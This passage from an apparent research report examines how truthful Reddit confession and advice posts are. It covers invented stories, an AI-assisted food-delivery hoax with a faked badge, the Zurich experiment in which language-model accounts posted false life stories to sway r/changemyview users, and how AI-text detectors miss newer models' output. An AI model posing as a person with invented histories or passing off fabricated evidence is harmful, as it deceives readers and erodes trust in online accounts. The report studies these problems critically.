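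She then switched to quick, sensational stories. In one, a new girlfriend broke wind in bed, fled and stopped answering texts. She wrote it in about 20 minutes, and it got more than 2,500 upvotes and 300 comments. When she later used her real account to ask for advice about her own long-distance relationship, only two people gave any. With so few posts, luck could explain much of the difference, but the results are consistent with readers rewarding drama more than truth.

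The successful story embellished something that had happened to her. In real life she was the embarrassed one, and her boyfriend told her it was okay and kept talking. She retold it from his point of view, made the incident much worse and added four days of silence. Someone could do the same with a padded expense claim by turning $18 into $180 and adding a furious boss. Researchers who sort posts into "true" and "false" would have trouble classifying such posts.

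Moderators sometimes remove suspected fakes. Reagle describes a series of posts about two babies switched at a hospital. Within 51 days, the family had supposedly repeated its genetic tests, hired a lawyer and a private investigator, found its biological child, settled with the hospital and begun adoption proceedings. The posts later disappeared from three subreddits, and one carried the label "Suspected fake". The poster had also claimed that her husband recognised their story on a particular YouTube channel, but Reagle says the channel has no such story. This is a good reason to doubt her, but moderators rarely have even that much evidence, so they may remove true stories and leave false ones up.

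### Retelling for money

Popular posts earn money mainly for people who didn't write them. Mark Narrations, a YouTube channel that narrates such posts, had 168,000 subscribers and 180 million views when Reagle wrote his history of the advice subreddits. Posters have no control over these retellings and get no share of the income. Most posters therefore have no direct financial reason to invent a story, but a channel short of good material does.

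In Redditor's *I Paid 6 Writers On Fiverr To Make A FAKE r/EntitledParents Story*, the show's host paid six freelancers to write stories that could pass as real posts. He also admitted that he had read out fake stories before, and called them "very entertaining and realistic". Gawker's *Enjoy Obviously Fake Advice-Column Letters for What They Are* mentions Bennett Madison, a writer who revealed that he had made up letters to the advice column Dear Prudence.

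Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025) suggests that some people run automated accounts on r/AmItheAsshole to build up karma before selling the accounts, or to create drama that someone can recycle as TikTok videos and articles. Datomancer acknowledges that these are guesses.

Retelling also makes stories harder to count. Michet notes that narrators sometimes change the details to avoid detection. If three channels retell one invented story about a stolen bonus and each changes the company and the amount, a researcher could mistake it for three or four separate thefts.

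### A hoax with machine-made evidence

At the start of 2026, someone who claimed to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company posted on r/confession. The poster said the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing well-paid orders to those who accepted bad ones. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the post got 86,000 upvotes and a screenshot of it more than 36 million views on X.

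Casey Newton, a reporter at Platformer, asked the poster for proof. The poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next day, an 18-page report marked "Confidential". Newton then gave the photo to Gemini, Google's AI model, which detected the hidden watermark that marks images produced or edited by Google's AI. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted the account they had been using to talk. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied doing what the post described. According to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026), some news outlets had by then lent the allegations credibility.

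The evidence that a machine wrote the post is weaker. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that online detectors and AI assistants flagged the post as likely machine-written. Readers also noticed that the post was in much better English than the poster's replies to comments, but a person who writes poor English might ask a chatbot to tidy up a true story. The fake badge is therefore a better reason to reject the story.

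Newton admits that the report fooled him at first. He writes that for most of his career he would have trusted such a document, largely because it would have taken so long to make, but software can now produce one in minutes. A forum poster's supporting documents are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be.

Most disputed confessions never get this much scrutiny. The Daily Dot describes one on r/TrueOffMyChest by a man who said he had listed a bogus bachelor's degree on his résumé. Commenters accused him of using AI to write an "obviously fake story" and said that machine-written posts had become a problem on the forum. He could have answered them by naming his employer, but if his story was true, that would have risked exposing him.

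### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could change people's opinions in debates on r/changemyview. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the experiment ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers reviewed the models' comments before posting them.

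Some of the accounts had invented personal histories. Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that one claimed to be a rape victim and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 continued, and the experiment produced about 1,700 comments, or roughly 14 a day on a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day.

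The bans show that most of the accounts attracted some attention, but not whether anyone recognised the writing as a machine's or doubted the life stories. Ho doesn't mention any user who suspected the remaining 13 accounts. The moderators found out when the researchers told them, and informed the forum's 3.8 million users in late April 2025.

Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers admitted to breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators filed an ethics complaint. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers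 secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later promised an investigation and stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

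The experiment is relevant to confession boards because it shows that a few accounts could tell false life stories for months on a closely moderated forum without the moderators realising. The researchers didn't compare the accounts with human impostors, so the experiment doesn't show that machines lie more convincingly than people. The accounts also used their false stories to support arguments rather than to confess to anything, and the human review may have made the stories more believable.

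### What detectors can measure

A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It can't determine whether the story is true.

| | Written by a person | Written by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| True story | An employee describes padding an expense claim | The same employee asks a chatbot to write it up |
| Invented story | The Harry Potter wedding | A chatbot makes up a padded claim |

Someone who used detectors to find fakes would wrongly reject the true story in the right-hand column and accept the Harry Potter wedding.

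Detectors also make mistakes about who wrote a text. Let m be the share of posts that machines wrote, s the share of those posts that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = ms + (1 − m)f

Suppose machines wrote 200 of 10,000 posts, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1.7% of the rest. It will flag about 347 posts, of which 180 are machine-written and about 167, nearly half, are by people. Researchers who know both error rates can use the number of flagged posts to estimate how many machines wrote. But if the detector actually catches only 50% of machine-written posts, 347 flags would mean that machines wrote about 3.7% of the posts rather than 2%.

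*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports the 1.7% as the detector's false positive rate on Reddit. From January to November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit text, all of which could be false positives. The share then rose, but it stayed lower than on Medium, a blogging site, or Quora, a question-and-answer site, until the data end in July 2024.

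Posts from before late 2022 are therefore safer evidence in one respect, because language models wrote hardly any of them. But people were just as likely to invent them. CartoonsHateHer's Harry Potter bride and Settle's quotations both predate ChatGPT.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, another moral-judgment forum. They described machine-written text as marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a text only if the detector put the probability of machine authorship at 99% or higher, and they left out texts shorter than 250 tokens (roughly 190 words). The length limit excluded about three quarters of the comments and almost half of the posts, so the overall share could be higher or lower.

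The highest share of comments that La Cava and colleagues flagged as machine-written was 8.46%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. They suggest that teenagers were early adopters, and describe the forum's rate as high in every period they analysed. Those periods begin in January 2022, 11 months before ChatGPT was released, so some flagged comments may just reflect how teenagers write. Flagged comments generally got about as many upvotes as others, which suggests that voting does little to filter them out.

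Text from newer language models is harder to detect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested two detectors using 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. Four language models wrote a new text for each post's title, as well as replies to the posts. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

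| Detector | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.875 to 0.966 | 0.552 to 0.794 |
| Binoculars | 0.896 to 0.967 | 0.698 to 0.939 |

The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both worked fairly well on posts. On comments by the newest model, GLM-5.2, Fast-DetectGPT performed close to chance and Binoculars only moderately better. These texts came straight from the models, and text that a person edited before posting might be harder to detect.

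The researchers say they can't tell what share of recent Reddit posts machines wrote. They could only compare groups of subreddits, and they estimated that the machine-written share rose about two to three percentage points more on forums for factual questions than in a control group. Real posts from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22, which is evidence against a large increase in easily detected machine writing.

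False alarms may also affect some writers more than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. But if the gap comes from false alarms, researchers who delete every flagged post will lose a slightly larger share of true accounts by autistic people than by other users.

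### Whether readers can tell

There seems to be no controlled test of whether people can tell true forum stories from invented ones. Chelsey, who has written both, thinks telling them apart is almost impossible except in the most absurd cases.

Readers have rules of thumb for spotting invented posts. Michet lists as signs of a fake villains who misbehave in front of a security camera, divorces that take only weeks, and enemies who end up begging for forgiveness. CartoonsHateHer distrusts stories about husbands with strange obsessions. According to Amateur Criticism's *The Kind of Short Stories People Really Want to Read*, ornate and very specific writing makes a story on r/AmItheAsshole seem fake. But people who invent posts know these rules too. Chelsey, for example, deliberately kept her grammar imperfect and her details vague.

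Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) and found that the moderators' ways of spotting machine-written posts were slow and inaccurate.

A useful test would mix confessions that records can confirm with invented ones of similar length and style. Researchers could then count how many invented confessions readers believed and how many true ones they rejected. The second count matters because true confessions can describe behavior that seems implausible, such as stealing in front of a camera.

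### What an invented story can show

Some readers argue that it doesn't matter whether the stories are true. Gawker's article says advice letters and r/AmItheAsshole posts exist to provide collective catharsis, not truth. Michet thinks many readers know a story is fake and play along because an extreme case gives them more to debate.

An invented story can also be evidence of what people expect. Newton thought the delivery hoax was believable partly because DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and Uber had used secret software to evade law enforcement. The post's success suggests that many people think delivery companies would exploit desperate drivers, but it isn't evidence that any company calculates a desperation score. The document the poster sent set out a company's misconduct as an outsider would imagine it. A former ride-hailing engineer told Newton that companies don't put their sinister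 plans in a single document like that.

Popular fakes are limited evidence even of what readers expect. People may upvote a story because it is funny, without believing it. Inventors who want attention also choose slightly unusual events. CartoonsHateHer likes wedding disputes because they are "always slightly believable". Her stories may show how far she can stretch readers' belief, but not what readers think happens at most weddings.

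Invented stories can't show how often people break rules. Suppose ten people make up posts about padding their expenses, and all give unpaid overtime as the reason. A researcher could infer that the writers expected readers to accept that excuse. But they could have written the same ten posts whether 1% or 50% of employees pad their claims.

The replies to an invented post may contain better evidence than the post itself. When Chelsey invented a man who had fallen in love with a casual partner, readers replied with similar experiences that they said were their own. If an invented confession about expenses drew real ones in reply, a researcher who deleted the whole thread as fake would lose the real confessions too.

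## Forum accounts compared with other measures of rule-bending

Diaries, surveys and experiments include people who would never post on a forum, because researchers ask every participant the same questions. Most of these measures rely on people admitting what they did, so they don't give the true rate of misconduct either. But their errors differ from a forum's, which makes the comparison useful.

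### How often people lie

In diary studies, people record every lie they tell. Using this method, DePaulo and colleagues found that college students told an average of 1.96 lies a day and other people told 0.97, according to *A few prolific liars in Japan*.

A few people tell a large share of the lies, so these averages can make daily lying seem more widespread than it is. Serota and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults about their lies over a single 24-hour period. According to Grigoryeva and Robbins's summary in *Every Forest Has Its Shadow* (2024), 60% reported no lies, and 5% told nearly half of the total. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* also found that a few prolific liars reported nearly 40% of all lies.

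The closest forum figure comes from r/AmItheAsshole, where deliberate dishonesty appears in about 2% of posts. This is a share of posts, while Serota's 40% is a share of people, so the two can't be compared exactly. Still, 2% looks low for something that two in five adults do on a given day. One likely reason is that most lies are too trivial to write about. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, participants reported an average of 2.89 white lies a day and only 0.69 big ones. Another likely reason is that a successful lie doesn't start an argument, whereas someone usually notices a broken promise and is annoyed by it. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* found broken promises in 9.0% of the forum's posts.

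Prolific liars can also make a forum misleading about the typical person. In a hypothetical company, 1,000 employees submit 400 padded expense claims in a year, and 50 of those employees submit 200 of them. If a forum contained a random sample of the padded claims, about half of its posts would come from 5% of the workforce. The forum would be representative of the acts, but a reader could easily conclude that the typical employee pads claims routinely.

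People who often bend a rule and write that everyone does it may be mistaken but sincere. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, people who said they lied more also thought that other people lied more, with correlations above 0.47.

In the same study, self-reported big lies correlated at only 0.149 with cheating on an anagram task. Some people may have lied in the survey, or the people who lie to their partners may not be the ones who cheat on puzzles. Either way, a survey of lying is a poor guide to who will cheat, so forum accounts that differ from such a survey aren't necessarily wrong.

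### Asking about the past hour

People forget minor misdeeds, so some researchers ask about them almost immediately. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) covered moral and immoral acts of every kind. The researchers recruited 1,252 adults aged 18 to 68 in the United States and Canada and signalled them at five random times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. The researchers described such experiences as "surprisingly frequent".

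If everyone had answered every signal, the study would have covered 18,780 separate hours, including those in which nothing happened. Participants were also asked about good deeds, which confession boards leave out. They were asked about both acts they had committed and acts done to them, which allows a check on under-reporting. Every theft from a person has a thief and a victim, so if many more people report being stolen from than stealing, some thieves are probably keeping quiet. The check is rough because one thief can have several victims and people may disagree about what was wrong.

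Sampling by the hour is a poor way to study occasional rule-bending. Someone who pads one expense claim a month, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., does so in one of about 360 hours. The study asked each person about 15 hours, so it had about a 4% chance of catching that claim. If a tenth of the participants padded a claim every month, the study could expect about five reports. A forum is much better for collecting examples of rare acts, because people can write about anything they have ever done, but not for counting them.

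### Cheating for money

Many experiments, like the prediction game used to test survey answers, pay people according to what they report about a private roll of a die. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies of more than 44,000 people in 47 countries and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

If a die paid $1 for each spot, honest players would earn $3.50 on average, and those who always claimed a six would earn $6. People who gave up three quarters of the extra $2.50 would average about $4.13. That average could mean that a quarter of them always claim a six while the rest tell the truth, or that everyone exaggerates a little. The result held when researchers raised the payment 500-fold and when people reported up to 50 times.

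Abeler and colleagues think that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Reputation matters less on an anonymous forum, but the wish to be honest might still discourage people from inventing a confession. This is only mild evidence against the view that most anonymous posters are making things up, because people who invent stories for fun may not think of it as lying, and the dice players had money to gain instead of upvotes.

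*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, reviewed 565 experiments covering a wider range of cheating games. Grigoryeva and Robbins report that the review found that 42% of men and 38% of women lied on average, and that younger people were more dishonest. Data Colada, a research-methods blog, objects to combining the experiments, arguing that even studies in which people flip a coin in private and report the result differ too much for a meaningful comparison. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* also reports that an experiment's design affected how people behaved. There may be no single rate of cheating to compare with forum accounts.

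Grigoryeva and Robbins ran a different game, which shows how much circumstances matter. A computer picked a number from 1 to 6 and showed it to the participant, who then told another player what it was. If the other player chose the correct number, each received the equivalent of $10. If not, they received different amounts, which only the participant knew in advance. The other player didn't exist, as the researchers later explained. Overall, 53% of the 962 participants sent a false number.

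| Effect of a successful lie on the participant | Effect on the other player | Participants who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $0.50 | Gains $5 | 37% |
| Gains $0.50 | Loses $2.50 | 39% |
| Gains $5 | No change | 57% |
| Gains $0.50 | Gains $5 | 61% |
| Gains $5 | Gains $5 | 73% |

In the game, more people lied for their own benefit when nobody else lost anything, although they also stood to gain ten times as much. An employee who thinks a large company won't miss $18 may see padding a dinner claim as a similarly harmless lie. People on system-gaming forums often say that nobody was harmed, and the game's results are some evidence that this affects their decisions.

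### What people keep secret

Posters on confession boards may write mostly about sex and relationships because that is what people hide. For *The Experience of Secrecy*, Slepian, Chun and Mason asked 2,000 people to describe a secret they were keeping and sorted the answers into 38 categories. They then asked three groups of 200 people, all recruited online, whether they had ever had each experience and whether they had kept it secret. On average, people were keeping secrets in about 13 categories and had told nobody about their secrets in five or six of those.

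The most common secrets people had told no one were thoughts about someone other than their partner, sexual behaviour, lies and romantic desires. The mix on r/confession was similar, with sex among the most common topics. A confession board may therefore give a fairly realistic picture of people's secrets but a poor one of their rule-bending, because many secrets don't involve breaking a rule and people often bend rules without hiding it.

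Petty theft, however, is unusually secret. Slepian and colleagues noted that most of the thefts people described were small, such as keeping too much change. Among people who had the relevant experience, theft ranked fourth of the 38 categories for how often they hid it from everyone. Cheating at work or school ranked tenth, and drug use ranked last. Friends and colleagues are therefore poor sources on petty theft, and an anonymous board may be one of the few places where people write about it. But a thief who has told nobody in person may not volunteer it on a forum either, whereas the survey asked about it.

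The setting may also have affected the answers. Slepian and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 200 people picnicking in New York's Central Park, who reported an average of 3.1 categories of secrets that they kept from everyone, compared with 5.1 to 5.7 in the online groups. The picnickers may have been less willing to admit to such secrets in public. They may also have had more people to confide in, since they reported more secrets that they kept from only some people.

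Strangers seem to be a natural audience for some confessions. Grigoryeva and Robbins found that people concealed things more from family members than from strangers, but least from spouses and partners. They quote the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote that a stranger often hears confidences with "the character of a confessional". However, people may have little need to hide things like expense claims from strangers, because few strangers ask about them.

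### Rule-breaking over a year

Grigoryeva and Robbins's survey is more useful than their game for estimating ordinary rule-breaking. In summer 2022 they asked 1,281 US adults, drawn from a panel designed to represent the population, about 37 things people might conceal. Of the 712 who were working, 81 (11.4%) said they had broken workplace rules in the past 12 months, for example by fudging a time clock. Of the 884 who were married or dating, 46 (5.2%) said they had been unfaithful. Of all 1,281 respondents, 36 (2.8%) admitted theft or property damage, and 114 (8.9%) admitted betraying the trust of a friend, relative or colleague.

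These counts have not been adjusted to match the population, and they are probably too low, because many people deny misconduct even in a confidential online survey. The response rate was also only 4.6% after accounting for people who had never joined the panel, and those who refuse surveys may behave differently from those who answer them.

With a count of forum posts, researchers could use such figures to estimate how readily people post about different acts. If N is the number of people who did an act and p is the posting rate, then for two acts a and b

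p_a / p_b = (posts about a / posts about b) × (N_b / N_a)

In the survey, 46 people admitted infidelity and 81 admitted breaking workplace rules. If a confession board had 100 posts about infidelity and 20 about breaking workplace rules, someone who had been unfaithful would be almost nine times as likely to post about it as someone who had broken a workplace rule (5 × 81/46 = 8.8). This assumes that people were equally willing to admit both acts in the survey and that nobody invented a post. The post counts are made up because no study of a confession board has counted either act.

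The table shows how few of these behaviours have counts from both sides. A dash means that no count exists.

| Behaviour | Estimate that doesn't depend on who posts | Presence on forums | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 40% of US adults in a 24-hour period | Deliberate dishonesty in about 2% of r/AmItheAsshole posts | Under-represented |
| Violating someone's privacy | More than 10% of the moral worries that US adults described in a survey | 2.3% of r/AmItheAsshole posts | Under-represented |
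| Breaking workplace rules | 11.4% of workers in a year | – | – |
| Infidelity | 5.2% of people in relationships in a year | – | – |
| Theft or property damage | 2.8% of adults in a year | – | – |

The two figures in the privacy row are the most comparable because both are shares of people's accounts of possible wrongdoing, though the researchers classified the two sets of accounts differently. Workplace rule-breaking is the ordinary conduct that matters most here, but it is not even known whether forum accounts show more or less of it than other measures do.

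### Reddit and the opioid epidemic

Researchers have compared forum text directly with outside records most thoroughly for drugs. Smith, Lavertu and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions*, collected about six million Reddit comments from 2006 to 2022 that named an opioid, including by slang names and misspellings. To find Americans, they assumed that users who had posted in exactly one local forum, such as r/Philadelphia, lived there. This gave them 1,689,039 users, about 15% of whom had mentioned an opioid.

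For each month, the researchers counted how many of these users' comments mentioned each type of opioid and compared the result with overdose deaths recorded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. For synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, the correlation between mentions and deaths was 0.89.

That number overstates the match, because any two things that rise over the same years will correlate. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared month-to-month changes, which removes the shared upward trend.

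| Drug type | Outside record | Correlation | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids | Overdose deaths | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Heroin | Overdose deaths | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Natural and semi-synthetic opioids | Overdose deaths five months later | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Fentanyl | Forensic laboratory reports | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The correlations of changes are all positive, so Reddit comments followed the epidemic's ups and downs as well as its general rise. Official death figures arrive months late. When Smith and colleagues added recent Reddit data to six-month-old figures, the average error in predicting deaths from synthetic opioids fell by about 14%, but predictions for heroin and for the natural and semi-synthetic drugs didn't significantly improve.

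During the pandemic, the share of comments about opioids stopped tracking overdose deaths. Deaths accelerated in 2020 and 2021, but the share levelled off or fell because people were writing so much more about other things. If opioid comments rise by 20% while all comments rise by 50%, their share falls by a fifth. Someone who counted confessions of expense padding as a share of all posts could similarly conclude that padding had declined when the forum had only become more popular for some other reason.

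The comments are a much worse guide to how many people use each drug. Reddit users mentioned heroin 2.1 million times and fentanyl 394,000 times, although synthetic opioids now cause most opioid deaths. Some of this difference is to be expected, since the comments go back to 2006, before fentanyl became widespread, and fentanyl is far more potent, so its share of deaths overstates its share of users. But people also mentioned naloxone, which reverses overdoses, slightly more often than the painkiller oxycodone, and most of those naloxone comments can't have been about getting high.

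Smith and colleagues didn't separate comments about using a drug from other mentions. *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit to Investigate Opioid Use*, a review of the field, points out that researchers who study drug forums often assume that the people posting use drugs. *Signals of increasing co-use of stimulants and opioids from online drug forum data* acknowledges that this assumption may inflate estimates of how many people use each drug. The assumption would be a much bigger mistake for all of Reddit. The comments naming heroin came from 1.47 million Reddit users, who wrote an average of 1.4 such comments each, so at least 60% of them must have mentioned it in only one comment. People describing their own addiction would probably mention it more often.

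Reddit comments tracked trends in opioid deaths but not the level of opioid use. They are probably less informative about petty rule-bending. Deaths from synthetic opioids were 22 times as high in 2021 as in 2013, and few habits change that much. Drug use was also the experience that people in Slepian's surveys were least likely to hide from everyone, so they probably discuss it more freely than theft. There is also no monthly national count of padded expense claims to compare with the posts.

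### Who writes the posts

About 11% of US adults use Reddit, according to Smith and colleagues, and its users are more likely than other Americans to be male, young, White or Hispanic, and to have been to college. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* reports that 44% of users are aged 18 to 29. *Signals of increasing co-use* cites estimates that about half of Reddit's subscribers are American, 8% British and 8% Canadian. Almost all of the writing is in English, so a confession about falsifying an expense claim in Jakarta or São Paulo is unlikely to appear there.

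The surplus of men probably makes little difference to how dishonest the posters are. If Reddit's users, about 64% of them men by the estimate Reagle cites, lied at the rates men and women do in the cheating games, their average rate of lying would be 40.6%, compared with 40% for an evenly split group. Age could matter more, since people in their twenties are less likely to have a company credit card and more likely to have a shift supervisor.

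Demographic differences probably affect the kinds of acts in the record more than the amount of misconduct. Grigoryeva and Robbins found that most groups concealed similar amounts but different things. When a survey has too many young men, researchers can give their answers less weight, but Reddit doesn't publish its users' age or sex. The site-wide figures may not fit individual forums either, since the people who ask r/AmItheAsshole about weddings probably differ demographically from the drivers who discuss surge pricing with each other.

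Most users also write very little. In 2022, Reddit had more than 57 million daily users, and people wrote about 2.86 billion comments and 422 million posts. That is about 50 comments and seven posts per daily user that year, and fewer per person, because different people visit on different days. These averages don't show what share the most active users wrote. If a few people write most of the posts on a system-gaming forum, a thousand posts might describe the habits of only a few dozen people. Counting each account once can reduce this problem, but not if those people use throwaway accounts.

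### Which kinds of candour researchers can test

Comparing forum accounts with outside measures is most useful for testing whether the accounts are representative, as long as both use the same categories. Sorting a random sample of r/confession posts by Grigoryeva and Robbins's 37 topics would fill in the table's empty cells. The comparison would still depend on how honestly people answered the survey. For conduct that leaves written records, an audit of randomly chosen expense claims or tax returns would be a better standard, though auditors also miss some violations.

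Matching totals can't show that individual accounts are true. The correlation with overdose deaths, for example, would hold even if all the comments about fentanyl were jokes, as long as people joked more as deaths rose. To test whether accounts are true, researchers need to know what each poster did. They could record whether people cheated in an online game, as in the experiments on survey methods, and then invite them to write about it on an anonymous board. That would reveal both false denials and false confessions, although people who write by invitation may be more careful with the facts than those who seek an audience.

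Posters' reasons are the hardest part of their accounts to check, because surveys also rely on people's word for them. Experiments can get closer by changing the circumstances and watching what people do. If posters say they pad claims because the company won't miss the money, researchers could vary who loses money from a lie, keep the liar's gain the same, and see whether more people lie when the loser is a large company. Even then, the result would show only that the reason holds for people in general, and a particular poster might still have padded the claim to pay the rent.

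## How much of this text is in the corpora that train language models

Confession boards probably supply less than 0.01% of the text in an open web corpus, and forum discussions of family, friends and relationships perhaps 0.5%. Both are rough estimates from broader categories. How much of the text reaches a model also depends on what developers filter out, repeat or rewrite.

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Reddit text described below, 100 words come to about 124 tokens.

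### Forums in a web crawl

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages collected since 2007. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled each page in a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens with one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or product page. They had a large language model label a small part of the crawl, then trained much smaller programs to imitate its choices and label the rest.

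| Category | What it covers | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs (format) | One person's experiences and opinions | 22.9% |
| Comment sections (format) | Discussion forums such as Reddit, and comments under articles | 8.3% |
| Question-and-answer forums (format) | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange | 0.8% |
| Social life (topic) | Family, friends, relationships and community | 4.8% |

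None of the categories covers confessions. The closest match is forum pages about social life, but the table doesn't show how many pages fit both descriptions. If topic and format were independent, their share would be 4.8% of 9.1%, or about 0.44%, which is roughly 870 million of the 200 billion tokens.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for the sample as a whole. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between topics and formats on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) and found about 0.10. But it could be wrong for this pair, since people may be keener to discuss their relationships on forums than, say, their plumbing. For a single topic T and format F, the researchers used

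NPMI = log[p(T,F) / (p(T) p(F))] / log[1 / p(T,F)]

where p(T,F) is the share of text with both labels. A score of 0 suggests independence, and 1 means that the two labels always occur together. If the score is k, solving for the joint share gives

p(T,F) = (p(T) p(F))^(1/(1+k))

Forum pages about social life would make up 0.24% of the sample with a score of −0.1, 0.72% with a score of 0.1, and 1.1% with a score of 0.2. Most of the pairs the researchers measured scored close to zero, so 0.44% is a sensible middle estimate.

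Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. Where the large model was confident, the small programs matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. That is accurate enough for a large category but could be a problem for a tiny one. If a category really makes up 0.44% of the sample and the programs wrongly add 1 in 200 of the other tokens to it, more than half of its contents will be mistakes. False admissions of rare acts cause the same problem in surveys.

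Even an exact figure for forum pages about social life would be a poor measure of rule-bending, because most of those pages probably concern weddings, in-laws and break-ups in which nobody broke a rule. Accounts of rule-bending could also easily be classified under other topics. The finance and business topic includes human resources, so it might include a post by an employee who claimed $80 for a $62 client dinner, and a shoplifter's post would fit under crime and law.

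Blogs, which are also first-person writing, hold about 50 times as many tokens as the estimate for forum pages about social life. Bloggers often write under their real name or a long-standing pseudonym, for regular readers whose opinion matters to them. If models learn how people describe their own conduct mainly from first-person text, most of their examples come from writers who have more reason to look good than someone using a throwaway account.

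### Reddit in Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, from web pages, code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Reddit (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). The Reddit text came from Pushshift, an archive of the site's posts and comments, and runs from December 2005 to March 2023.

The paper gives the size of the Reddit portion as 80 billion tokens in one place and 89 billion in another. The whole corpus has 3,059 billion, so Reddit makes up 2.6% or 2.9% of it. Web pages supply far more, at 2,479 billion tokens, but Reddit supplies more than ten times as much text as either the public-domain books (6 billion) or Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined (4.3 billion).

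Dolma's Reddit portion contains 377 million posts and comments. Reddit's users wrote almost nine times as many in 2022 alone, so Dolma includes only a small fraction of what people have posted there.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on WebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page qualified if the Reddit post that linked to it had a karma score of at least 3. Reddit's voters therefore helped to choose the pages, but the corpus left out Reddit posts themselves. For example, it could have included a news article about a story posted to r/MaliciousCompliance, but not the original post.

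### An estimate for confession boards

Suppose that confession boards have produced one million posts of 200 tokens each, and that Dolma kept them all. Those 200 million tokens would make up 0.25% of the Reddit portion, using the smaller figure for its size, and 0.0065% of the whole corpus, or about one token in 15,000.

The post length is based on Yang and Huang's study of r/confession, which gives an average of 153 words. The study calls this the sentence length, but it appears to be the length of a post, since few people write sentences that long. At Dolma's ratio of tokens to words, 153 words is about 190 tokens. Reagle's estimate of about 400 words for a typical Reddit post would give nearly 500 tokens.

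The figure of a million posts is a guess. Yang and Huang collected 17,563 posts from r/confession between April and October 2018, which suggests a rate of 30,000 to 35,000 a year. At that rate, the board would take about three decades to reach a million, so the figure is too high for r/confession alone but plausible as a round number for several boards together.

Moral-judgment and advice forums would add more text. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* collected 369,161 posts from r/AmItheAsshole over four years. At 500 tokens each, those posts would contain about 185 million tokens, nearly as many as the million short confessions.

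| Assumed posts | Tokens per post | Total tokens | Share of Dolma's Reddit text | Share of Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, confession boards | 200 | 0.2 billion | 0.25% | 0.0065% |
| 1 million, confession boards | 500 | 0.5 billion | 0.63% | 0.016% |
| 10 million, all the kinds of forum in this report | 500 | 5 billion | 6.3% | 0.16% |

The last row is deliberately generous. Even so, these forums would supply only about one token in 600.

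If a tenth of the million short confessions were about ordinary rule-bending, such as padded claims and petty theft, they would contain 20 million tokens, or about one in every 150,000 tokens in the corpus. The tenth is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real proportion. Even that small share of the corpus would be around 16 million words, about as many as in 160 long novels.

### What Dolma's rules remove

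The estimates assume that every post survives, and many don't. Soldaini and colleagues removed:

- posts shorter than 400 characters (about 85 words) and comments shorter than 500
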